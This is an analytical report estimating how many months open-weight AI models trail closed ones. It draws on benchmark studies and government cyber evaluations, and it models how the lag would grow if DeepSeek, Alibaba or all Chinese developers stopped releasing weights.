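# How far open-weight AI would fall behind if its leading developers stopped releasing weights

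## What it means for open models to fall behind

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training, many billions of them in a large language model. They hold nearly everything the training run produced, so anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer. The most capable models are closed. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through websites, apps and programming interfaces (APIs). The best open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot, and trail the best closed models by a few months. If those companies stopped publishing weights, how far the gap grew would depend mainly on who still published them and how quickly closed models kept improving.

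"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". It doesn't specify the licence, and the developer may keep the training data secret. The law firm Baker McKenzie compares an open-weight model to a finished cake that the recipient can decorate, and an open-source model to the recipe. A developer with only the weights can alter the model, but learns less about how to make the next one than it would from an open-source model.

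### Lag in time and gap in score

The closed frontier is the most capable set of models that the public can use only through their developers' services. The open frontier is the most capable open-weight model on a given date. Neither includes models that laboratories have not released in any form, so the open frontier is usually further behind the strongest model in existence than published comparisons suggest.

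The distance between the open and closed frontiers can be expressed as a score gap or a lag. The score gap is the difference in benchmark points on the same day. The lag is the time since the closed frontier first reached the open frontier's current level. If C(t) and O(t) are the best closed and open scores at date t, the score gap is C(t) − O(t). The lag is t − s, where s is the earliest date on which the closed score was at least O(t).

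An invented example shows how the two can differ. Suppose the best closed model scores 56 on a test in April, and the top closed score rises by two points a month after that. In July a leading open developer releases the weights of a model that scores 56, then stops releasing weights. The following April another developer releases the weights of a model that scores 62.

| Date | Best closed score | Best open score | Score gap | Lag |
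|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, last leading release | 62 | 56 | 6 | 3 months |
| October | 68 | 56 | 12 | 6 months |
| January | 74 | 56 | 18 | 9 months |
| April, just before the new release | 80 | 56 | 24 | 12 months |
| April, just after it | 80 | 62 | 18 | 9 months |

Suppose instead that the closed developers made no progress after July. The score gap would stay at six points until April, but the lag would still reach 12 months, because it is measured from the day the closed frontier first passed 56. A long lag can therefore go with a small difference in what the models can do, if the closed frontier has advanced slowly. Near the top of a test, where the closed models have almost no points left to gain, a gap of two or three points can also go with a lag of many months.

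### What happens to the lag after a stop

Nobody can recall published weights. A developer can delete its own copy and put later versions under a stricter licence, but the copies on other people's machines will keep working. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) notes that a developer has less control over how others use a model once the weights are out, and that the safeguards on its servers do not apply to copies run elsewhere. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Running the strongest models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, so not everyone who has the weights can make equal use of them. But stopping new releases cannot make the best open models less capable, and a company that used an open model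 for some task in July can use it for the same task a year later.

A stop holds the open frontier in place. In the formula above, O(t) stays constant and therefore so does s, so the lag grows by exactly one month per month. This already happens between releases. The lag is lowest on the day a model is published, when it is called the release lag, and then grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open model. A stop by the leaders makes one of these intervals longer.

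The interval ends when a successor, meaning a developer that still publishes weights, passes the last leading release. The lag then drops to the successor's release lag. In the example, the leader's release lag was three months and the successor's was nine, so a successor that keeps to nine months could match the July model in January at the earliest, six months after the stop. From then on, the lag ranges from nine months to nine months plus the wait between the successor's releases, regardless of the leader's old record. The lag a few years after a stop therefore depends mostly on the successor.

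Outside developers can train a published model further, and if one of them improves it enough, that developer becomes the successor and the open frontier advances a little. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that many Chinese laboratories began this way, building on Llama, the open-weight model of the American company Meta, before DeepSeek and others had strong models of their own. But a successor's current release lag may understate how far behind it would be after a stop, because it can now download and study the leaders' newest weights and would then have only the old ones.

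### Three kinds of stop

Since the outcome turns on the successor, an estimate has to say which developers have stopped.

In a narrow stop, only DeepSeek and Alibaba withhold their weights. Several other Chinese developers close to the open frontier, such as Z.ai (GLM) and Moonshot (Kimi), would keep releasing theirs, and one of them might pass the last open DeepSeek or Qwen model within a single release cycle. In a Chinese stop, all the leading Chinese developers withhold their weights. The new open-weight leader would have to come from elsewhere, for instance from Amazon, which released an open-weight model called Ergo in December 2026. In a general stop, every developer near the frontier withholds its weights, whatever its country, and the new leader would be a smaller company, a university group or a non-profit, with much less computing power.

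The phrase "if the leading developers stopped" can therefore describe both a scenario where the lag hardly changes and one where it grows for years. Much of the apparent disagreement about how much the open frontier depends on a few companies may come from people imagining different scenarios.

In each of these scenarios, a developer has stopped if it no longer releases the weights of models that would advance the open frontier. A company that keeps its best model on its own servers has stopped in this sense, even if it publishes smaller models every month. If the company sells public access to its best model, that model counts as closed in the comparison.

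### The Beijing talks and DeepSeek's policy

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models. According to Knobloch's summary in *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models*, two of Reuters' three sources said the talks covered open models as well as closed ones. Two thought any limits might apply only to future models, which would make sense because released weights can't be recalled. Officials had not decided whether to impose limits or what form they would take.

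In May a group of Chinese legal experts had already proposed a tiered system. Developers would only have to notify the authorities of simple open models, while advanced models would go through a security review. Developers would keep the best models unpublished or restrict them to domestic use. By August, Cheung and Wang (2026) judged in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the government was converging on something similar. This report does not count a model as open-weight if only people in China may download it, so if such a rule covered every company's best model, it would amount to Chinese developers no longer releasing the weights of their best models.

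The next step was milder. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reported that on 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft catalogue that would ban or restrict the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, including large language models. Within a week, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. The account added that the controls would not cover foreign use through APIs, websites and apps, so they would apply to transfers of the technology itself, including weights. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights also went public that month, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go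 Public* (2026) noted. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke judged that Beijing did not intend to shut off the supply for now but wanted it known that it could.

DeepSeek drew a similar line between weights and services in its own rules. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The company now approves online deployment and the release of weights separately, so a model that it has cleared for its website does not automatically qualify for download, as *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains. It grades each new model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The grade in each area comes from a comparison with other companies' models as well as its own analysis:

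- L1: the model is below the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights after its ordinary safety assessment.
- L2: the model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but is below the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close the model comes to its red lines, apply safeguards, test the model with its server-side protections removed, and consider releasing it in stages.
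- L3: the model matches or exceeds the leading closed models. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if it has documented a safety margin between the remaining risk and its red lines.

A new ethics committee of at least seven people must also approve L2 and L3 weights, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

The boundary between L1 and L2 lies close to the open frontier. A model below it in every risk area can be released with little scrutiny but would not change the lag, so the extra scrutiny falls on the releases that would. The boundary does not match the frontier exactly because, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out, DeepSeek grades by risk area and ignores overall rankings. A model could in principle lead the open field in translation, for example, and still be L1 in every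 risk area. This seems less likely for a general-purpose model that leads in programming, because programming skill carries over to cyberattacks.

The boundary between L1 and L2 also depends on what other companies release. If Z.ai or Moonshot publishes a stronger model, the next DeepSeek model is more likely to count as L1. If all the other companies stop releasing weights, almost any DeepSeek model that improves on its predecessor will be L2 or higher. Even if no company stops, a staged release or a slow committee review would add each day of delay to the release lag.

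It is hard to tell how strictly DeepSeek will apply the policy, because the company relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits. 刘 doubts that such voluntary commitments always survive a conflict with commercial interests. Those interests could favour either withholding or releasing weights, since a company that profits from being open has a reason to judge its safety margins sufficient.

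DeepSeek says in the same document that it will continue to release open weights. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) lists the company's reasons, which include faster research, outside inspection of how models behave, and letting users keep their data on their own machines. Ten days after the Reuters report, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). He then said that AI must be "secure and controllable". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against taking the first remark as a settled endorsement of open weights, because the phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 government plan that predates large language models. Webster thinks Beijing has yet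 to decide how to balance openness against control. Beijing can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, but up to August 2026 it had allowed their strongest open releases.

### What an estimate needs

No one appears to have published a forecast of how far open models would lag if their leading developers stopped releasing weights. Calculating the lag requires four inputs.

The starting lag is how many months behind open models are when the leading developers stop releasing weights. A three-month error in it causes a three-month error in the lag for the following months, until a successor surpasses the leaders' last open release.

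The successors' computing power limits how strong a model they can train with the methods they have. It is usually expressed as a compute ratio, which is how many times more computing power a closed leader has than a successor. The ratio for a single training run can differ a good deal from the ratio for all of a company's research, so it is necessary to specify which one is meant.

Better methods can make up for some of the missing hardware if they reach the successor. The diffusion delay is the time between a closed developer's first use of a method and a successor's working use of it. This delay is currently short partly because the leading open developers publish weights and technical reports that others can learn from. It might grow if those developers stopped releasing weights.

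Finally, the speed of the closed frontier affects the lag once a successor is setting the open frontier. If the successor needs two months to make the progress that closed developers made in one, its lag grows by half a month every month; if it keeps pace, its lag holds steady. While the open frontier stands still, the lag grows by a month every month, however fast the closed developers move. Their speed also determines how large a gap in ability a given lag represents, since a model nine months behind is much further behind in ability if closed models improved quickly during those months.

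## Measured lags between open and closed models

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones from January to May 2026. Under stricter rules, the same data give a lag of six or seven months. Other researchers' figures for 2026 range from about three to ten months. Most of that spread comes from which tests the researchers used and how close a score they accepted as a match.

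### Epoch AI's daily comparison

Epoch AI published the four-month estimate in May 2026. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch fits to each model's results on many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores about 130 on this scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch calculated a lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and took the average. For each day it went through the same steps:

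1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far.
2. Compare it with every model that had ever held the overall record, allowing for uncertainty in the scores.
3. Find the most recent date on which the record holder was not significantly better than the open model.
4. Count the days since that date.

Epoch allows for uncertainty with a technique called the bootstrap. It draws benchmark results at random from its full set, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and refits the whole index to the new set. Repeating this many times shows how much each score depends on the particular results Epoch has. Epoch always compares two models within the same random set, so a draw that raises every score favours neither.

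Under Epoch's rule, an open model has caught up if it beats the former record holder in at least 5% of these random sets. It can lose in 19 sets out of 20 and still count as level, because the evidence does not rule out a tie at the usual statistical threshold. The rule favors open models, and probably favors those with few benchmark results more, because their scores vary more from one set to the next.

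The average lag under this rule was four months. Epoch also tried a stricter rule, in which the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the closed model's, and got six months. The average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

Counting near-equal scores as ties can shorten a measured lag by months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, has an ECI score of 149.94, just under GPT-5's 150.00. Under the strict rule, GLM-5.1 had not caught up with GPT-5, so its lag is measured from GPT-5's launch on 7 August 2025 and comes to eight months. If a difference of 0.06 points counts as a tie, the lag is measured from the last day on which a model of GPT-5's level still led. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, so that day was 17 November and the lag is about four and a half months. The 5% rule is looser still and can treat a model as level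 when it is a point or more behind.

The strict rule matches the formula t − s because it counts from the day the closed frontier reached the open model's score. The lenient rule measures how recently the open model might still have passed for the best in the world. Both are reasonable, but a calculation based on the formula should use the strict rule's six months rather than the lenient rule's four.

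### Converting the score gap into months

Epoch's scores allow a rough check. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.35 in April 2026, a rise of about 1.1 points a month over eight and a half months. At that pace, the closed frontier needed a little over seven months to gain 8 points, or about six and ten months to gain 7 and 11 points, the ends of the confidence interval. Measuring from OpenAI's o3, in April 2025, gives a slower pace of about one point a month and a lag of eight months.

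These conversions are calculations from Epoch's table, not figures Epoch published. They agree with Epoch's own illustration of the gap, which likened 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

Seven months is nearly twice the headline figure, mainly because the 5% rule shortens the lag in months but doesn't affect the score gap. Epoch calculated the score gap directly from its best estimate for each model, so the seven months should be compared with the strict figure of six months. The remaining one-month difference may come from rounding and from the closed frontier advancing in jumps, since dividing the score gap by an average rate assumes steady progress.

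Another source of error is that Epoch refits the index as new results arrive, which changes old scores. In the table behind its October 2025 estimate, o3 scored 144.2 and GPT-5 (at medium effort) 150.0. By May 2026, o3's score had risen to 147.3, while GPT-5's had not changed. Three points equal nearly three months of progress at the pace above, so a difference of a month between two editions is weak evidence of a real change.

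The lag also varies widely around its average. Until 19 April 2026, the best open models in Epoch's table still scored just below GPT-5, and the strict lag had passed eight months. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had been the first closed model to pass that score, in November, so the lag fell to five months. Many other studies report only the release lag, so their figures will tend to be lower than a daily average for the same models.

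### Epoch's earlier estimates

In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of three months (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3) for the period since January 2023. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. For each ECI level that both groups had reached, Epoch measured how long after the first closed model the first open one arrived, then averaged over levels instead of days. It again treated scores as equal if they were not significantly different. DeepSeek-V2, for example, counted as matching GPT-4 with a score of 125 to GPT-4's 126, but still came out about 14 months later.

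The interval is wide because the lag varied so much. In the summer of 2024, Epoch rated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, so there was no measurable lag until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

A third Epoch AI estimate compares Chinese and American models. Epoch found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. It counted two models as equal if their scores were within one point. Epoch says this gap resembles the one between open and closed models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

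Still, seven months is twice the 3.5 months that Epoch found for open models over almost the same period. Meta's Llama models probably account for part of the difference, since they shortened the open-closed lag in 2024 but not China's lag, because Meta is American. The fixed one-point margin is probably also stricter than a significance test. Now that Chinese companies make the top open models, the two comparisons should produce similar results if they use the same rule.

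### Public and private tests

Epoch warns that its four-month estimate may be too low, for a reason that affects every estimate based on public benchmarks. The questions are public, so they may end up in a model's training data. A developer may also keep adjusting a model until its score on a well-known test goes up, which researchers call hill-climbing. Both raise the score more than the model's ability on other work. If open developers do this more than closed ones, public benchmarks will understate the lag.

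The LessWrong study *how far behind are open models* (2026), by a group that includes Håvard Tveit Ihle, who runs the WeirdML benchmark, compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight whose questions are private. The group set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. This gave about 110 comparisons. In the most recent data, open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

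Several features of the study increase the lag measured on private tests. To keep private questions from leaking, some testers run open models through third-party hosting companies, whose copies can perform slightly worse than the developer's own. OpenAI had access to some of the FrontierMath problems, and some of the ARC-AGI questions had been exposed through APIs, which may have raised closed models' scores on two of the "private" tests. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open ones, which gives the closed group more chances to cross a threshold early by luck.

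The method also measures how long open models took to reach each threshold after closed models did, which is slightly different from how far a new open model trails the frontier. An open model that crosses several thresholds at once adds a data point for each, including thresholds that closed models had passed long before. One data point attributed to Kimi K2.5 was a lag of about ten months, though the model was not that far behind the frontier when it was released.

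The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar pattern using a different method. It tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, on the public programming benchmark SWE-Bench Verified and on PortBench, a private one in which models rewrite a program in another language. The scores below, in per cent, come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

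| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 |

GLM-5.2 was six points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test, SWE-Bench Verified, and 36 behind on the private one. Over-optimisation is one possible reason for the difference. Others are that scores on SWE-Bench Verified are close to the maximum, which leaves less room for models to differ, and that the two tests involve different kinds of work. Poor hosting is an unlikely reason, because CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check the set-up.

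Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. Opus 4.7 was two months old at the time, so that would put GLM-5.2 at most two months behind. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which was already four months old. Across all its tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, a release lag of six months.

The LessWrong group suspects that even private tests understate how far behind open models are in ordinary use, because developers train on the kinds of task that are easy to check automatically, which also make convenient benchmarks. Large closed developers also have more business customers, and so get more feedback from real work. The group calls this speculation, and it is hard to test because any new measure of "real work" soon becomes another benchmark.

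### Which tests count as catching up

Careful studies of the same two developers can disagree by months about when one caught up with the other. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The LessWrong study put the lag at 4.3 months because R1 crossed several of the thresholds that o1-preview had crossed. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also started from o1-preview but put the lag at 8.5 months, because R1 was still 12 points behind on that study's reasoning tests. DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated R1 in late May 2025.

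Cloutier and colleagues argue that no single set of tests can cover several years, because each benchmark suits a particular period and stops being useful once models have mastered it. They divide the history of language models into an early period, a reasoning period and a period of agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. For each period, they chose suitable tests and measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began it. In the agent period, open models took 4.8 months if the period began with Claude Opus 4.5 and six months if it began with GPT-5.2. GLM-5.2 was the open model that matched GPT-5.2, so their result agrees with CAISI's.

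This approach avoids saturated tests, but it depends on the choice of opening model, and the closed developers have advanced by the time an open model matches it. It provides little information about the lag in the middle of a period. Cloutier and colleagues concede that their scores don't establish which model is better. Kimi K3, Moonshot's model of July 2026, may score above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

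### Differences between skills

The lag also depends on the skill. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open model, entered a leaderboard for website code in first place. Developers vote on that leaderboard without knowing which model wrote the code. On professional knowledge work, however, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which under the usual Elo formula means winning about 63% of direct comparisons.

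Kimi K3 was well behind the strongest closed models on cyberattacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test in which the British and American government institutes asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the strongest closed models reached step 28.5.

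The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has expressed this kind of result as a lag in months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. On these, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. The second is the simulated network attack, which takes a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

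AISI puts less weight on the network result because it has few such simulations. A model can also stall in them either because it lacks the skill for one step or because it loses track of a long plan. The second explanation would fit the general impression that open models do better on short tasks than on long ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed the same pattern as GLM-5.2, with a five-month lag on the separate tasks and a worse result on the network.

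By October the estimate for cyber skills was at the upper end of AISI's range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3, then the best open model on Epoch's index of cyber skills, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. AISI had cautioned in the summer that its results did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Open models had a similar lag in September, about seven months, on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

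Mozilla tried to measure the lag in long tasks directly, using data from METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to the open and closed models and found open ones 4.4 months behind, which it says corresponds to closed models handling tasks 1.74 times as long. It gives the doubling time of task length as 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 for closed ones, meaning that open models were improving faster. The 1.74 ratio confirms that these labels are not swapped, since 4.4 months of growth multiplies task length by 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, if it doubles every 5.5 months, but by 2.19 if it doubles every 3.9 months.

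The fit does not justify predicting that open models will draw level in about 11 months, although they would if both trends continued. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and testers usually cover fewer open models than closed ones, so one or two strong open releases could change the slope of the open trend. The 4.4-month estimate is more believable than the two slopes because it agrees with other estimates from the same year.

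### Unreleased closed models

All these estimates compare open models with closed ones that someone outside the developer could test. Closed developers often finish a model months before they release it. GPT-4 was ready 218 days before its launch, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also estimate a delay of 114 days for Anthropic's Mythos, from an assumed end of training in mid-February 2026 to the release of Fable 5, the version for general use.

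Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April. In CAISI's results, it earned 57% of the available marks on the test with the Chrome flaws, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2, which were both public. Epoch includes only models with enough public benchmark results to calculate an ECI score, and it gives unreleased models as a second reason why its estimate may be too low.

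How many months this adds depends on the question. For someone choosing between an open model and a commercial service, it adds nothing, because neither Mythos in February nor GPT-4 during its months of testing was commercially available. For someone measuring how far the open frontier is behind the most advanced laboratory, the two delays above suggest adding roughly four to seven months at the time of those launches. That is an upper limit, since open developers also need time between the end of training and publication, though they may need less. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights 11 days later.

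Changes in these delays can also affect the measured lag. If closed developers spend longer on safety tests and open developers do not, the measured lag will shrink even though neither side has changed its pace of research. Cloutier and colleagues considered this as an explanation for the shorter catch-up times they found in 2026, but they doubt it because the delay before GPT-4 was longer than the one before Fable.

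### Whether the lag has a trend

In 2024 Epoch estimated that open models were about a year behind. That figure still circulates but is out of date, because the lag fell sharply during 2024. The LessWrong study puts its lowest point around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarised other groups' data, also reported that the gap had narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months.

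The studies disagree about how the lag has changed since R1. The LessWrong study found it growing again on both public and private tests, and the agreement between these separate sets of benchmarks makes the result less likely to be noise. Epoch's average rose from three months to four, but the later figure is well within the interval around the earlier one, and the study design had changed. AISI found that the lag on cyber skills shrank. Its internal tests of open models released from January to September 2025 showed lags of six to ten months, compared with four to seven months in 2026.

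Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest claim, reporting that open models have taken half as long to catch up in each new period. Catching up took 8.5 months in the second-to-last period and either 4.8 or six months in the last. If it took six, the time fell by less than a third. The pattern is based on only three periods, and the analysts chose the starting model for each, so it can't support much of a forecast.

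One such forecast has already failed. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a straight line to the lag on the main index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not take the date very seriously. Across 18 of the firm's benchmarks, the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout the period, and much of the improvement on the main index came from coding. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured a lag of 93 days on another of the firm's indices.

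Ninety-three days is still low compared with the previous two years, and Kimi K3 had already changed many people's estimates in July. Before its release, common estimates put China six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Mozilla's reading of Epoch's index on 1 September showed a gap of five points, down from an average of eight in the spring. At 1.1 points a month, that would be four and a half months, or less if the closed frontier had sped up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model probably did better on benchmarks than in practice, and guessed that it was six months behind, and at least four.

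The lag fell from about a year to a few months by early 2025 and has since gone up and down without a clear direction. A slow trend would be hard to detect because a single release, such as Kimi K2.6, can shorten the lag by three months.

### A starting range

The estimates for 2026 fall into a fairly narrow band once the rule and the tests are known.

| Source | What it compared | Lag in months |
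|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | ECI, daily average, January to May | 4, or 6 under the strict rule |
| Calculated from Epoch's scores | 8 points at 1.1 points a month | about 7 |
| *how far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *how far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 at release, all tests | 6 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Agent tests, time to match the first closed model | 4.8 to 6 |
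| AISI | Cyber tests, at release | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | Cyber index, October | 6 to 7 |
| Mozilla | METR task lengths | 4.4 |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis index, 3 December | 3 |

A reasonable estimate of the lag on the day the leading developers stop releasing weights is six months, with a range of three to eight. Epoch found a six-month lag under the strict rule, and CAISI got the same figure by running its own tests on its own servers. Three months would be right if scores on public tests carried over fully to other work and the stop came soon after a strong open release, as it would have in early December 2026. The upper end is eight months rather than ten because hosting problems, leaked questions and counting old thresholds all inflate the lag measured on private tests. If the leaders had released nothing for several months before they stopped, the upper half of the range would be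 the better guess.

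## What remains when the leaders are left out

Some of the developers who might succeed the leaders already publish weights, so current rankings show roughly how far behind they are. On 3 December 2026, leaving out DeepSeek and Alibaba did not change the lag, because another Chinese company, Moonshot, had the best open model. Leaving out every Chinese developer raised the lag from about three months to about six. On Epoch AI's scores for May 2026, the same exclusion raises it from six months to 17, but missing scores and the age of one American model account for much of the increase.

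These are the successors' lags, which would apply only once one of them had passed the leaders' last models.

### The ranking in December 2026

The December figures come from Raschka, who used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. The firm's main index changes its tests from version to version, so it is a poor guide to progress over several years. Artificial Analysis keeps the Progress Index on one scale with item response theory, a statistical method also common in school examinations. The method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so two models that took different tests can have comparable scores as long as enough other models took both. If a model has several effort settings, Artificial Analysis's *AI Trends* plots the one with the highest score.

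Raschka measured each open model's release lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score to the day the open model's weights came out. Near-ties do not count, as under Epoch's strict rule.

| Model | Score | First closed model to reach that score | Lag at release | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 368 | | | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days |
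| Ergo (Amazon) | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | 177 days |

Ergo was the best American open model. On 3 December it and Kimi K3.1 Pro were 84 days apart, but their release lags differed by 111 days. The gap on that date understates how far apart their developers were, because Ergo was two days old and Kimi K3.1 Pro had been out for a month.

In a narrow stop, the lag on 3 December would have stayed at 93 days, and Moonshot's next model would shorten it as usual.

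### A Chinese stop by date

If all the leading Chinese developers had instead stopped releasing weights on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain the best open model, and its lag would keep growing from 93 days. The closed frontier had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level on 1 September 2026, so a successor with a constant lag of L days would match it L days after that date.

If Amazon's models stay 177 days behind, they will reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's level on 25 February 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro will also be 177 days behind by then, so the lag will stop growing and stay at just under six months. The end of the leading developers' releases will have added 84 days to the lag.

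This assumes that Amazon publishes a slightly better model every day. If it instead published one every six months, each 175 days behind on release, the next would come out on 1 June 2027, by which time Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag would have reached 273 days, or nine months. The lag would then drop to 175 days and climb to almost a year before the following model. It would average nine months, with a low of six. Good releases from other American or European developers in between would keep the lag closer to six months.

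A slower successor changes the result more. On 3 December, Ergo trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro by 84 days of progress at the closed models' pace. A successor that advances at half that pace would need 168 days to match K3.1 Pro, while its own lag behind the closed models kept growing. The table is again based on continuous progress.

| Successor's pace relative to the closed frontier | Date it reaches Kimi K3.1 Pro's level | Lag on that date | Lag on 3 December 2027 |
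|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 25 February 2027 | 177 days | 177 days |
| Three-quarters | 25 March 2027 | 205 days | 268 days |
| Half | 20 May 2027 | 261 days | 360 days |

Until 25 February the lag is the same in all three cases, because Kimi K3.1 Pro sets it. For the first 12 weeks after such a stop, readers would therefore have to judge how well the successors were doing from the successors' own scores, not from the lag.

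A successor can also keep pace while staying a full year behind. It then reaches Kimi K3.1 Pro's level on 1 September 2027, after which the lag holds at 12 months.

It is hard to say which of these cases fits Amazon, because measuring a developer's pace takes at least two models and Ergo has no close predecessor. *Amazon launches Ergo, a cost-effective open-weights AI model* (Paul, 2026) reports that Amazon built Ergo's training infrastructure from scratch in 11 months. The gap between American open models and the closed frontier also varies. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, closer than DeepSeek's R1 (130 days) or Kimi K3 (95 days), and much closer than Ergo.

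### The same exercise for May 2026

Epoch AI's table of scores allows the same calculation for 28 May 2026, the last day of its comparison. The lags below follow the strict rule.

| Developers left out | Best remaining open model | ECI score | First closed model to reach it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 6.3 |
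| DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 9.7 |
| All Chinese developers | gpt-oss-120b | 140.8 | o1, 17 December 2024 | 17.3 |
| All Chinese developers and OpenAI | Magistral Small 1.1 | 133.2 | o1-preview and o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | 20.5 |

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, alongside its closed products. Magistral Small comes from the French company Mistral. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, also scores just above gpt-oss-120b and would give a lag of 16 months, but o1 had passed that level six weeks earlier.

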